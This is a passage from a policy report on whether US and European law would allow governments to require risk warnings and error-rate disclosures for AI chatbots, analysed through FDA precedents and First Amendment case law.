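The label for the stroke software could read, with invented figures: "Missed 8 of 100 scans that showed a stroke. Wrongly flagged 11 of 100 that did not. For adults only. A radiologist must review every scan." The company can provide all of this information because the software has one task, experts can establish the right answer, and the testers know which patients they included. The radiologist also does much of what a prescriber does for a drug.

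The FDA also partly addresses the problem of updates by letting a company submit a plan that describes how it expects to change the model and how it will test each change. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan would be harder to write for a general chatbot, because a change that improves its tax advice could make it worse at a task the company didn't think to test.

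Companion chatbots fall in between. They have a fairly clear use, regular personal conversation, and the French trial shows that researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to try it. A company could run a similar trial of its product and report how lonely users were after a month compared with people who didn't use it. With enough participants, it could look for groups that did especially badly, such as people who live alone, and begin to fill in Y. A trial in children would be much harder to justify, although children are the users legislators worry about most.

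The weakness of this approach is that companies can influence whether their products count as narrow. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Wrenly's maker can advertise "an answer at midnight", tell users in the small print not to rely on it for medical advice, and probably avoid the device rules, even though parents will still ask Wrenly about fever medicine.

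A regulator could deal with some of this by looking at what people use a chatbot for, whatever the company says its purpose is. Companies can find this in their own records. If a million people a month asked Wrenly about medicine doses, the regulator could require its maker to treat dosing as one of the product's uses and pay for an independent test of its dosing answers. The company could then publish the error rate beside those answers or have Wrenly send people to a pharmacist.

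## How far free-speech law limits compelled warnings

If a regulator ordered Wrenly's maker to publish an error rate beside Wrenly's answers about medicine doses, the company could sue. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it, and this protection extends to companies. A company can therefore go to court over a warning that an American legislature requires, even if the warning is true.

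### The two tests

The judge first has to choose a test, and the choice often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a law dictating what somebody must say normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government rarely can. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection, and judges can apply one of two tests that are easier for the government to meet.

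The more lenient one comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised for clients who had suffered injuries from a contraceptive device, and told them that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to say so, because an advertiser has little to lose by adding a plain fact that keeps customers from being misled. Under *Zauderer*, the government can compel a disclosure in commercial speech if the disclosure is:

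1. purely factual and uncontroversial
2. reasonably related to preventing deception or, in many courts, to another substantial interest
3. not unjustified or unduly burdensome

The other test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Court struck down New York's ban on ads that encouraged people to use electricity. The government can forbid commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To regulate any other commercial speech, it has to show that:

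1. its interest is substantial
2. the law directly advances that interest
3. the law is no more extensive than necessary

In practice, the two tests differ mainly in how much evidence the government needs. Under *Zauderer*, a sensible connection between the disclosure and its purpose is usually enough, while under *Central Hudson* a judge can ask whether the disclosure works. Migralto's heart attack warning should pass either test because it states a fact from an approved label, balances a benefit claim in the same ad, and takes a few seconds.

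Some judges would apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that correct misleading ads. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position, but it would matter for AI, because a company that hadn't run misleading ads could argue that it had nothing to correct.

### When a fact is controversial

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California law that made centres opposed to abortion post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but" an uncontroversial topic. *NIFLA* remains binding, and companies now cite it against warnings unrelated to abortion.

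The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, at first read *NIFLA* narrowly. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), it upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People disagreed about the danger, but the court said the notice didn't make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Berkeley still lost in 2020, when a lower court found that the city's rule conflicted with federal regulation of phones.

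Later rulings have been stricter about compelled warnings. Courts rejected California's Proposition 65 cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, which forms in fried and baked food, because scientists dispute the risks. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit rejected even a proposed glyphosate warning that listed which agencies considered the chemical a probable carcinogen and which did not.

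In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Texas food warning for a similar reason. The label would have told shoppers that foreign authorities disapproved of an ingredient. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposed the law, points out that the label didn't name the ingredient or give the foreign authorities' reasons. A shopper could easily have concluded that the food was dangerous.

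### What the cigarette cases say about evidence

The FDA has tried twice to put graphic warnings on cigarette packets. In 2011 it chose nine images, including a man smoking through a hole in his throat, and said they would reduce smoking. A federal appeals court applied *Central Hudson* in 2012 and struck them down for lack of evidence. The FDA itself had estimated that the images would cut the smoking rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it couldn't rule out that they would have no effect.

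In 2020 the FDA tried 11 new images with the more modest aim of improving public understanding of what smoking does. Another appeals court upheld them under *Zauderer* in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In January 2025 a Texas judge blocked the images on the separate ground that the agency had departed from the warnings Congress wrote.

A legislature that wants to defend a chatbot warning should therefore be careful how it states the warning's aim. A good comprehension experiment supports the law if the aim is for users to understand a risk, but if the aim is to stop them relying on wrong answers, the state needs evidence about behaviour, which is much scarcer.

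A court can also block a warning requirement if the warning is larger than the evidence supports. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring a health warning to fill 20% of certain ads for sugary drinks, because the evidence suggested that a warning half that size would be enough. A company could make the same argument against a risk statement that took up 19 seconds of a 30-second ad for a chatbot.

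### Social media warnings

The closest comparison for warnings about chatbots and mental health is a group of new state laws on social media. Colorado's would have required platforms to inform users under 18 about how social media affects their brains and health. A platform could do this with a pop-up that appeared after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeated at least every 30 minutes.

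In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the law eight weeks before it was due to take effect. He held that the notices were probably not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied. He reasoned that they weren't advertisements, that they described social media in general rather than a particular product, and that platforms had no economic motive to display them.

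The point about motive is too broad, since it would apply to almost any required warning. Hardly any company has an economic motive to warn its customers. The other two points are more useful to legislators. A statement about a named chatbot's risks in an ad for that chatbot is much closer to commercial speech than a pop-up about AI and mental health. In this respect, the drug-advertising model may be easier to defend than an on-screen warning.

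Colorado has appealed and filed its opening brief in May 2026, according to NetChoice, the trade group that sued. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) reports that 18 attorneys general are backing Colorado and describes the notices as "fact-based". *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that such warnings are subjective and that states are wasting money defending them.

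NetChoice has also challenged similar laws in Minnesota, California and New York. It sued New York on 13 November 2026, citing the Colorado injunction, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. The appeals court's decision in the Colorado case will probably influence the others. Any state considering a mental health warning for chatbots would be wise to wait for that decision.

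### Early rulings on AI disclosure

California had more success defending AB 2013, a law on training data. It requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, covering 12 topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. xAI, which makes Grok, sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely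 applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

California's win was narrow. Bernal said that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood, and that evidence might yet show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her which dataset to check, but the law doesn't require a list of individual works. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

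A climate case suggests how the same court might treat other AI disclosures. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court's decision of 9 November let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. Those assessments call for predictions and value judgments on a contested subject, and California had no evidence that reporting suppliers' emissions would reduce them. The ruling is preliminary, so both sides can still bring more evidence.

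By this reasoning, a chatbot's error rate on a fixed set of questions resembles a company's own emissions, because the company can measure it. A judgment about whether a model could help cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk assessments. California's SB 53 requires that kind of judgment from the largest developers, so it may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than AB 2013.

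xAI wants courts to be much stricter. In a Supreme Court brief in March, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech should typically face strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit has "radically expanded" what counts as commercial. If the Supreme Court agreed, even a requirement to publish plain facts about a model could be hard to defend.

### The drug rules under the same tests

The FDA defended its 2023 rule on the major statement in the language of *Central Hudson*. It said the rule "directly advances two substantial Government interests": ensuring that ads leave a truthful impression and that patients are better informed when they make decisions. It cited a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court called the government's interest in accurate commercial information substantial.

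This defence is strong overall, because the companies already had to state the risks and the extra cost is small. But a company could have a better chance by challenging only the limit on distracting pictures, which the Distraction Study didn't support.

The plan to end adequate provision is much harder to defend. HHS uses *Zauderer*'s terms, saying that the added risks are "factual and uncontroversial" and that advertisers would keep the rights they had before 1997. Each statement in a brief summary may well be factual, but having to read them all out is a burden, especially as the FDA itself predicts that some companies will stop advertising.

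Zywicki bases his objection on a 1976 Supreme Court decision that protected commercial speech partly because people benefit from the free flow of commercial information. Although Dinerstein is a physician who dislikes drug ads, he also expects the plan to face legal problems (*From Snake Oil to Social Media*, 2025). He cites *Thompson v. Western States* (2002), in which the Court struck down a ban on advertising certain pharmacy-made drugs. The government feared that patients would press doctors for unnecessary prescriptions, but the Court said the government can't suppress truthful ads to stop people from making bad decisions.

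*Western States* concerned a ban, and the Court suggested a warning as a less restrictive alternative. So the case supports a short risk statement but counts against one so long that it works as a ban. Adequate provision is also an obvious less restrictive alternative, since companies have used it for decades. The experiments in which people remembered more from a shorter list would also help companies challenge a long statement.

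Dinerstein adds that courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That objection looks weaker, because Congress wrote the brief summary requirement into the statute and the FDA created the exception itself.

### Three warnings for a chatbot

The table applies the tests to three short texts that a state might require.

| Text | Factual and uncontroversial? | Evidence that it helps | Likely result |
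|---|---|---|---|
| "This is AI" | Yes | Almost none | Lawful |
| "Answers may be wrong" | Yes, for a chatbot that answers factual questions | Weak and mixed | Lawful if the law is narrow |
| "Use may harm your mental health" | Disputed | Slightly lower trust from a similar warning, but no clear change in behaviour | Unlawful as a general warning |

"This is AI" is the easiest warning to defend because the company knows it is true, no scientist disputes it, and it prevents a simple kind of deception. California's rule for adults fits *Zauderer* especially well because it applies only when a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. New York's notice every three hours fits less well because it goes to many people who already know.

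For the same reason, the notice is the least useful of the three, as the null result for the "AI, not human" banner suggests. This might not matter under *Zauderer*, but under *Central Hudson* a company could use that result to argue that the notice doesn't directly advance the government's interest.

Even a plainly worded disclosure about an algorithm can be challenged in court. New York requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Retailers lost their first challenge to the rule. In their appeal brief, *NRF v. James* (2026), the National Retail Federation argues that the notice is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

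Mandatory labels on people's own work are even more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* reports that a California judge struck down a law on AI-altered election content that required satirists to add a disclaimer, which would "kill the joke". That objection doesn't apply to a chatbot's notice about itself, because the notice doesn't interfere with anyone's satire.

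Companies would struggle to argue that "answers may be wrong" is controversial, because ChatGPT already displays a similar line. They would have a stronger case against a broad notice, since a judge could find one that also covers art, as New York's vetoed notice did, more extensive than necessary. A company could also cite the weak results for ChatGPT's warning among medical students.

The warning "Use may harm your mental health" has the same problem as Colorado's notices. The French trial of personal conversations with chatbots would support a narrower warning about loneliness. But the company could reply that the trial didn't test its product, and a judge might consider the warning misleading for that reason.

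Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that portray a product as harmful than about those that explain how it works. If so, free-speech law makes it easiest to require the statements that companies mind least. The best way around this is probably to require a specific, measured fact about each product, such as "wrong in 12 of 100 questions about medicines". There is some evidence that people rely on AI more sensibly when they know where it fails. But a regulator would have to define the test first, because a figure isn't uncontroversial if OpenAI can report 2% and an outside tester 50%.

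A fair balance rule that told AI companies to state their "main risks" would have a similar weakness. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children, because it required businesses to "opine" on what was harmful. AI companies have no approved label to copy, so they too would have to give opinions on what was harmful unless a regulator first decided which risks to name.

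### Federal attempts to override the states

A state or city warning can survive both free-speech tests and still be overridden by federal law, as Berkeley's was. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace the states' rules.

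An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding state AI disclosure rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI regulation. Some House members want federal disclosure rules instead, and their AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the FTC set requirements for disclosing information about training data. A national standard would spare companies from following many different state rules, but a weak one could leave users in stricter states with less protection.

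### Europe

Companies in Europe also have a right to free expression, but courts there weigh it against aims such as public health and ask whether a measure is proportionate. In 2016 the EU's highest court upheld combined picture and text warnings that cover 65% of the front and back of cigarette packets. A company that challenged the chatbot notice in Article 50 of the AI Act would have to argue that a notice of one short sentence is disproportionate.
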